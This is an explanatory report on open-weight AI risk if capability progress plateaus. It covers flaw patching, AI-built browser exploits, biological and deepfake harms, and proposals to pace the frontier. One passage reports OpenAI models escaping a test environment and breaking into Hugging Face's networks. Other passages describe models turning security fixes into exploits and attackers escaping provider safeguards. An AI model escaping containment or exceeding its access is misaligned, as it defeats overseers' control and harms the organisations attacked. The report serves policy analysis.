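Defenders gain nothing in the first six months, because open models are still improving as fast as defences are. After that their exposure shrinks, and it ends once they have finished preparing for the last new capability. The 18-month preparation time is an invented figure, and some organisations would need much longer, but even they could eventually finish if the threat stayed fixed.

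The threat could still grow during a plateau. The same weights can do more with better software around them, and Toner warns that a new technique could suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking. Attackers could also afford more attempts as computing became cheaper.

Defenders would also lose an advantage they have now, which is access to closed models stronger than anything an attacker can download. After a plateau, both sides would eventually have equally strong models. Defenders could still search their own code for flaws before publishing it, and they could fix a flaw for everyone at once, whereas an attacker has to find one that hasn't been fixed.

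### Can patching use up the flaws?

Mozilla's engineers fixed 271 flaws in a single release of the Firefox browser after searching its code with an early version of Mythos Preview, according to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*. Zero-days are flaws that attackers can use before the software's maker knows about them. Mozilla says the model found no flaw that an elite human researcher couldn't have found, and concludes that the flaws are finite and that defenders can now find them all.

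The case is strongest if models stop improving. If a model can find N flaws in a program, and each full search finds a fraction f of those that remain, then after k searches

flaws left = N × (1 − f)^k

If a model can find 1,000 flaws and each search catches 30% of those that remain, 28 are left after ten searches. Each better model raises the number of findable flaws by finding ones that earlier models missed, and a plateau would end those increases. New code would still add flaws, and if developers introduced 20 between one search and the next, the number left after each search would settle at about 47. Mozilla sees a risk that AI-written code will become too complex for people to understand, in which case flaws could multiply as fast as models find them.

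Attackers can still exploit a flaw after developers have fixed it, until users install the update. When an open-source project publishes a fix, the changed code shows where the flaw was. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested how well GLM-5.3 could use that information. The model built a web page that could steal files from the computer of anyone who visited it in Firefox, without any clicks. The model succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, for about $1,000 each.

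Preparation cost much more. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including building a realistic test environment, though a criminal group could reuse such an environment for later attacks. The attacks on the most recent versions also depended on a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October after the researchers reported it. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome failed after about another $100,000 of computing. The experiment therefore shows that a downloadable model can attack at least one well-maintained browser.

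Keeping source code secret gives less protection than it used to. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 21 security updates for the core of Windows, whose source code is not public, and the model turned eight of them into attacks that let an ordinary user take full control of the machine. Software makers can respond by issuing updates faster, as Firefox and Chrome now do every week, but GLM-5.3 needed only 12 hours for its quickest attack.

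In *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) agrees with Mozilla that the technology favours defenders, provided they can patch and get the patches to users quickly. Many defenders can't do this. A critic of open releases argues in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week while a hospital cannot. A plateau would give the hospital years to catch up, but only with equipment that somebody still maintains. If the maker of a scanner or an industrial controller has gone out of business, a model that can break into it today will still be able to in ten years, so the owner would have to disconnect or replace the device.

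### The dispute over an open Mythos

The first large test of these arguments began in April 2026, when Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders. They used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Commentators then argued about what would happen when anyone could download an equivalent model. The podcast host Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states obtained Mythos.

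Lambert, who works on open models, replied that week in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*. He recalled that earlier alarms about GPT-2 and GPT-4 had faded, and argued that a general ban on open models would be the wrong response to a specific risk. He guessed that a model of this size would need about 100 data-centre chips and cost roughly $10,000 a day to run, putting it out of reach of most amateurs. He also expected open models to take 6 to 18 months to reproduce a closed model's abilities, and called that delay a blessing. He was unsure how many flaws defenders could fix in the meantime, and which ones nobody would ever fix.

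The delay was shorter than that. Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August and held the weights back for two weeks while it tested safeguards and gave security partners early access, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The model still scored somewhat below Mythos Preview, but Zhipu said it had found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, some of them about 40 years old, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). Hardware was also a weaker barrier than Lambert had suggested, since an attacker can pay a hosting company by the token instead of renting 100 chips.

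The predicted disaster didn't follow at once either. In early October Lambert wrote that an open Mythos in April would have been more or less fine, because little had visibly changed more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out. A run of critical disclosures followed, including one affecting the code-hosting company GitLab, and people called it "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely stands by his view but admits he is nervous about it, and doubts that "fine" is the right word for an expensive and turbulent period.

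The number of disclosed flaws is an ambiguous measure of harm. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that disclosures had already jumped after the Mythos announcement, and a disclosed flaw is often one that a defender has found and fixed. Figures on successful attacks would be more informative. Two months without a catastrophe is evidence against the most alarming predictions, but is too short to show what criminals will do once they have built tools around the model.

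### Marginal risk

Much of this dispute is about marginal risk, the harm that a model adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools:

marginal risk = expected harm with the model − expected harm without it

If criminals cause $10 billion of damage a year with the tools they already have, and would cause $11 billion if they also had a new model, the new model's marginal risk is $1 billion a year. The $10 billion baseline has to include damage they could do with older open models and any closed models whose safeguards they can get around.

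The marginal risk may be small for ordinary cybercrime. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, had seen no increase in the use of zero-days by mid-September. He explains that criminals want easy money and can still get it by exploiting years-old flaws, because so many victims haven't installed the fixes. He expects criminals to adopt AI quickly if it can carry out a whole attack for them. The marginal risk is probably higher for well-defended targets such as Firefox, where an attack used to require scarce experts.

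Measuring marginal risk one release at a time can also mislead. If each of ten successive models makes possible $1 billion more in yearly damage than the one before, together they add $10 billion a year, although each increase looks minor on its own. This problem would mostly disappear in a plateau. Once an open model had matched the frontier, another of equal ability would add little risk unless it was much cheaper to run, and withholding it would protect hardly anyone.

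Any estimate of the harm from open models should also subtract the attacks they help prevent. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems and moved through several of its internal networks over a weekend. The company's investigators had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, but the closed models they tried first blocked the work because their safeguards couldn't distinguish investigators from attackers. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the investigators switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they ran on their own machines, and did in hours what would usually take days. Running the model locally also meant they didn't have to send the log's sensitive data, including stolen passwords, to an outside provider.

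The intruder was a combination of OpenAI models, including one that OpenAI had not yet released, according to Fortune (2026). Brookings says the models broke in inadvertently after escaping from a test environment, and uses the case to argue that open models are not inherently less secure. The case shows that keeping weights private doesn't prevent every attack, and that defenders need a model that won't refuse their requests. But it is a weaker argument for publishing the most capable models. Hugging Face says the case is not an argument against safeguards on closed services. Developers could solve much of the problem by giving verified defenders a less restricted version.

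### Biological weapons

Defending against biological attack means having vaccines and protective equipment ready, detecting outbreaks early, and making dangerous materials hard to buy. Toner's examples include screening orders for synthetic DNA and developing a universal flu vaccine. All of these take years, so a plateau would help, but unlike fixing a known software flaw, the work would never be finished.

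Open weights remove one of the existing protections. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* concludes that companies can no longer detect misuse when a model runs on the user's own hardware. Someone trying to make a weapon would still need materials, equipment and some laboratory skill, and a DNA supplier can refuse a suspicious order whatever model the customer used.

Even a constant yearly risk adds up over time. If the chance of a successful attack is 1% a year, the chance of at least one over 20 years is 18%. If better defences cut the yearly chance by a fifth each year, the 20-year chance stays below 5%. A plateau would therefore be much safer if governments kept working on defence, but that work might be harder to fund without alarming new models.

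It is unclear how long the buffer is in biology. By 2025, OpenAI's own tests suggested that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in making known biological threats. Toner, writing that year, took this to mean that the buffer for that capability had already begun. AISI warns that its results for hacking can't be applied to other fields.

### Fake images

For sexual images of real people, the buffer ran out years ago. Lambert wrote in April that image generators were well past their first red line, because anyone can use open ones to make such images without the subject's consent. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute (*Deepfakes on Demand*, 2025) found almost 35,000 downloadable models for making images of particular people, with nearly 15 million downloads. Women were the subjects of 96% of the models. Most were small adapters for existing image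 generators, which could be made from as few as 20 photographs in about 15 minutes on a home computer.

A plateau would do little for victims of fake pictures. They can't do anything beforehand to make the next picture harder to produce, and generators from 2022 are already good enough to make it. Another still-image generator therefore adds little risk, even though the total harm is high. Video is different, because convincing results needed newer models. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove images of child sexual abuse from the internet, found 3,440 AI-generated videos of such abuse in 2025, up from 13 in 2024.

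Defence here mostly means limiting circulation and punishing those responsible. Websites can remove images and the models that make them, as Civitai did with at least 50,000 models. Better detection software could speed up removal, and during a plateau it would not need constant updates for new generators, but it would still work only after someone had made the image.

### What governments can do after a release

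Governments can't recall published weights, but they can find out what a model can do and warn the people it threatens. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested GLM-5.2 and found that it was probably the most capable open model at hacking when it came out, though well behind the best closed models. Testing closed models is even more useful, because it shows what open models will probably be able to do some months later. Toner says better forecasts could lengthen the buffer, as could a modest delay before each open release, such as Zhipu's two weeks.

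Stricter controls would be expensive and would become less effective each year. Controls on nuclear weapons have taken decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, and they have been enforceable partly because the weapons depend on scarce physical materials such as enriched uranium, as the Knight First Amendment Institute notes. A model file, by contrast, can be stored on an ordinary disk. If progress plateaued, restrictions on building frontier models would eventually become hard to enforce too, because the frontier would stay at a fixed level of ability that became cheaper to reach.

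Spending on defence would stay useful for longer. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* argues that Washington and the industry put resources into restricting access to models while underfunding efforts to make infrastructure harder to attack. A plateau would strengthen this argument, because a water company that replaced its old controllers would not have to worry that next year's model could break into the new ones too. Governments could pay for such replacements and require manufacturers to support their devices for longer.

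They could also regulate the companies that host open models. Few people can run the largest ones at home, so most attackers would have to rent them, and a hosting company can monitor its customers just as the developer of a closed model can. This protection is currently weak. Ament and colleagues triggered no safeguards at any provider while building their Firefox attacks, although they described the work as a security exercise. Monitoring would also cover fewer attackers as hardware improved. If running costs fell tenfold over seven years, an attack that costs $1,000 today would cost about $100, and more attackers could run it on their own machines.

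## What if the frontier is held back on purpose?

Companies or governments could also create a plateau deliberately, to give safety researchers and defenders more time. *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies in July 2026, asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to slow automated AI development. Companies and governments have not created a plateau since then, but their steps and proposals show how one might work.

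### Anthropic's delay

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) called for slower gains in capability so that work on the risks could keep up. The plan had three steps: AI companies would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees have, democratic governments would work with the industry to govern the pace, and the United States would seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its chip controls.

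*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed on 30 November with principles for legislation and a list of steps Anthropic had already taken. The company had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, according to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026).

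The delay affects one training run at one company. Anthropic can still improve its methods and existing models, and its competitors can keep training. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had reached a natural break between models and would use the chips for post-training instead. Outsiders can't tell, although evaluators inside the company could. Even if the whole public frontier had not advanced during those six weeks, open-weight models would have gained only about 1.5 ECI points on it at the recent rate.

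Amodei also wants a law that makes companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve future ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. The aim is to keep AI systems from building their successors faster than people can follow. A company could still train a new model during the wait and sell it.

### How much time would these steps buy?

Deliberately holding back the frontier would change very little, according to the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports that Anthropic's six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2–3 days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

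The group's computer model assumes that better AI systems speed up the research that produces the next ones. It starts from the group's forecast that AI research will probably become fully automated in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. For this estimate, pre-training stops for six weeks but research continues. Anthropic therefore still makes most of the improvement it would have made in that time, and only about 5% to 7% of the delay carries through to dangerous capabilities.

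A repeated waiting period has a larger effect. Lifland's estimates assume that the wait applies to every new model, and the estimate for the longer wait also assumes that it begins in January 2027. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the group's model separately to estimate the delay to superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability.

| Waiting period | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to automating nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
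|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60–90 days | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months | 126 days (60-day wait) |

Gould and Bostock explain that the effect is modest because researchers carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. The delay can still be longer than the wait itself, because each late model also does its share of research late. In a simple version of the loop, the pace of research is proportional to the ability of the model doing it, and

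g = r × e^(−g × w)

where r is the growth rate without a wait, g is the growth rate with one, and w is the length of the wait. Suppose that ability would otherwise double every four months. A 60-day wait lengthens the doubling time to about 5.2 months, so three doublings take 15.6 months instead of 12. That is a delay of 3.6 months, but growth remains exponential.

The dates in these forecasts depend heavily on the assumptions. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) built a variant in which AI systems are slower to learn which research results have real value. Changing that one assumption delayed the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 20 months, from June 2027 to February 2029. The estimates are therefore better for comparing measures than for predicting when anything will happen.

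None of these measures comes close to Amodei's goal of an extra year or two, which the September essay argued could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

### OpenAI's limit on perplexity

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed a different kind of limit in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Developers would compare their progress by the perplexity of their base models, which measures how well the models predict text. They would then agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross them until they had better ways to understand and monitor AI. One possible milestone is a successor to today's monitoring of models' written reasoning.

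Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. If these are natural logarithms, the perplexity is about 2.

A cap on perplexity would cover better training methods as well as larger training runs. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a comment by someone at METR pointing out that a limit on computing power would miss much of the progress from using it more efficiently.

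The measure needs a correction before companies can compare their models. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 91. Log-perplexity divides that loss by the number of tokens, so it is 0.70 for a model that splits the passage into 130 tokens and 0.50 for one that splits it into 182. The second model then appears to be much further past the limit. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, raises this problem because Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's. OpenAI staff replied that the correction is easy.

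Cheating would be harder to prevent. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity but could be extremely capable. Davidmanheim thinks perplexity is still harder to manipulate than most alternatives.

The larger weakness is that companies could continue post-training. Ivanov's result for open-weight models implies that a cap could at most halve the speed of progress, assuming closed models behave the same way. Open developers who had not yet reached the limit could keep improving their base models, so the cap would narrow the gap between them and the leaders. Outsiders could measure the perplexity of published base models directly, but they would need access to a closed company's models to check them.

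### Government vetting before release

*Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, August 2026) described several measures that could slow the industry in practice. One was a White House plan to vet frontier models before their wide release. Another was a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for a standards body that would test frontier models. OpenAI had also paused development of some models while it worked on possible alignment problems.

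According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the US Commerce Department has already ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, citing national security. Amodei wants the government to be able to block companies from training models or using them internally, as well as from releasing them to the public. Lifland agrees but expects disputes over individual decisions, because the science of assessing models' risks is still weak.

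Vetting is particularly important for open-weight models because nobody can reliably withdraw them later. But an American test would not stop Zhipu or Moonshot from publishing weights in China. If the test delayed only American open models, developers would have another reason to choose Chinese ones.

Vetting that covered only public releases would also let companies keep using stronger models privately. Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI R&D* uses a METR chart to compare Anthropic's internal and public models from late February to late September 2026. The internal models were ahead by an average of about five points on a version of the ECI. If a point on that version equals a point on Epoch AI's, the lead was about 3.6 months of progress at the frontier rate Ivanov cites, 16.6 points a year. A freeze on releases could therefore make public models plateau while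 the companies' internal models kept improving.

Brinton would allow laboratories to use only publicly released models in their research. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggests a similar rule, a 60-day wait that starts only when the public gets the model. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) summarises his argument that a model too dangerous to release is certainly too dangerous to use for building its successor. Either rule would make private progress more visible, but it would also give companies a reason to release models sooner, which would give open developers stronger models to learn from.

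### Would open-weight developers catch up and pass?

A deliberate limit would stop only the developers who accepted it, so the others could catch up and pass them, whereas a technical limit would probably stop open developers at about the same place as the leaders. The table shows what would happen if the leaders stopped completely, using the earlier estimate that open models are 6.6 ECI points behind and gain 1.1 points a month.

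| Months after the leaders stop | Open developers keep their pace | Open developers slow by half |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6 points behind | 6.6 points behind |
| 6 | level | 3.3 points behind |
| 12 | 6.6 points ahead | level |
| 24 | 19.8 points ahead | 6.6 points ahead |

Amodei accepts that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A pause of one or two years would erase that lead unless Chinese developers slowed down too.

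Supporters of a slowdown reply that Chinese developers depend on American chips and on distillation, which means learning from stronger models. Chhabra (2025), who works for Anthropic, told the US Senate that access to advanced chips and chip-making tools was the most important controllable factor in whether China could close the gap. Anthropic has also published two scenarios for 2028. In one, the United States tightens export controls, disrupts distillation and keeps its lead. In the other, it does neither, and Chinese companies catch up. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei supports three bills on chips.

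Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument, but open developers do depend on distilling frontier models, and distillation would help them less as they caught up. They would still have other ways to train their models. In the table, if their progress slows by half, they draw level six months later but can still pass the held-back frontier.

In practice, the leaders would probably restart before that happened. They would still have their chips and researchers, and perhaps also stronger unreleased models and better training methods. If training became three times as efficient during a one-year freeze, the first run afterwards would be equivalent to one with three times the computing power. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) avoids delaying training partly because improvements would build up in this way. A freeze by the leaders alone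 is therefore more likely to end when open developers get close than to last until those developers are far ahead, and progress after the restart could be unusually fast.

Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China. The AI Futures Project would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States was serious, then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the project would restart research but proceed as slowly as it could without losing.

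### What scenarios such as *AI 2027* leave out

*AI 2027* has one ending in which the race continues and another in which the leading American company slows down to make its systems safer. *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like "AI 2027"...*, an essay written soon after, objects that open models have no role in either ending. The scenario uses the term "open source" once, in passing.

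The essay argues that this omission may matter most in the slowdown. A company that slows down may be less likely to lose control of its own systems. But people could use even less capable open models to make biological weapons or carry out other attacks, and a slowdown would delay the advanced AI that might defend against them. In the scenario, a model in February 2028 can plan the release of "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image molecules that could destroy much of the natural world. If open models are a year behind, anyone could download a model with that ability by February 2029.

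Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, replied in the comments that few groups want to make such weapons, and that by the time open models could help them, vast numbers of superintelligent systems would be watching for attacks and preparing defences. Kokotajlo expects models a year behind to be irrelevant during an intelligence explosion, because AI would be improving itself so rapidly. Kokotajlo was not confident of this and invited the critic to write an alternative scenario.

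This reply is more convincing for the race than for a long slowdown. The slowdown in *AI 2027* is brief, and the public gets superintelligent AI in mid-2028. If progress stopped for years before that point, there would be no superintelligent defenders, and open models would have time to catch up. The lag is also shorter now than the year the essay assumed. But a long pause would give people more time to prepare ordinary defences, and the most dangerous capabilities might never arrive if open developers stopped too. The criticism is therefore strongest against a slowdown that holds back only the leading companies.

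### Would a freeze protect the largest companies?

In *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, Allyn (2026) reported in September that critics told NPR a slowdown among the largest companies could consolidate their power just as many others are trying to catch up. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry regulate itself and notes that Amodei's company was winning the race when it called for a slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably to the plan.

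If a freeze applied only to the leaders, smaller companies could catch up and the leaders would lose much of their ability to charge more, which is the opposite of what these critics fear. The leaders are more likely to become entrenched if the rules apply to everyone and are expensive to follow. Suppose testing and audits cost $20 million per model. That would add 4% to the cost of a $500 million training run but 20% to the cost of a $100 million one. The leaders would also benefit if they could privately use stronger models that nobody else was allowed to build.

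Governments could design the rules to reduce this problem. A fixed limit on capability leaves smaller developers free to grow until they reach it, and weaker models could be exempt from testing. But if the rules banned open weights near the limit, smaller companies would lose the models they now build on, and customers would have fewer alternatives to the large companies' services.

### What would an agreement have to cover?

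Holding the public frontier in place would require every developer able to pass it, open or closed, to agree not to release anything stronger. At present that means at least the leading American and Chinese companies. A single developer that broke the agreement could end the plateau, and if it published the weights, no later agreement could restore the old limit.

An agreement that covered only releases would leave companies free to build stronger private models, so each would have to trust that the others were not preparing to break the agreement. A more stable agreement would also limit internal use and the training of stronger models, including post-training. Lifland and Zach Stein-Perlman, a commenter on Davidmanheim's post, would also limit the computing power that companies use for AI research. Otherwise companies would keep developing better methods, and a theft of those methods could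 suddenly end the slowdown.

Governments would need ways to check compliance. annawang suggests that developers file a short digital fingerprint of each model's exact weights with an auditor before using the model internally. The auditor could then confirm how long the company had waited, but would not learn of models the company never registered. Finding unregistered models would require inspectors, reliable records of where large numbers of chips are, or both. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, recommends that the United States and China use their AI talks to write joint guidelines and prepare verification methods.

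Small-scale changes to existing models would be almost impossible to police. A commenter on the *AI 2027* essay gives the example of a small open model that became competitive with frontier models at high-school mathematics after $4,500 of extra training. Inspectors might find a $30 billion training run, but not thousands of $4,500 projects. The agreed limit would therefore have to leave a margin for the capabilities people could add to models already in circulation.

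An agreement to hold back the frontier would also have to cover more developers as training costs fell. If the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability fell threefold a year, a model that costs $500 million to train today would cost about $2 million in five years. If it fell 1.5-fold a year, the model would still cost only about $66 million. An agreement among a few large companies could hold for the first year or two, but after that governments would have to bring in many smaller developers or finish the safety work that the pause was meant to allow.
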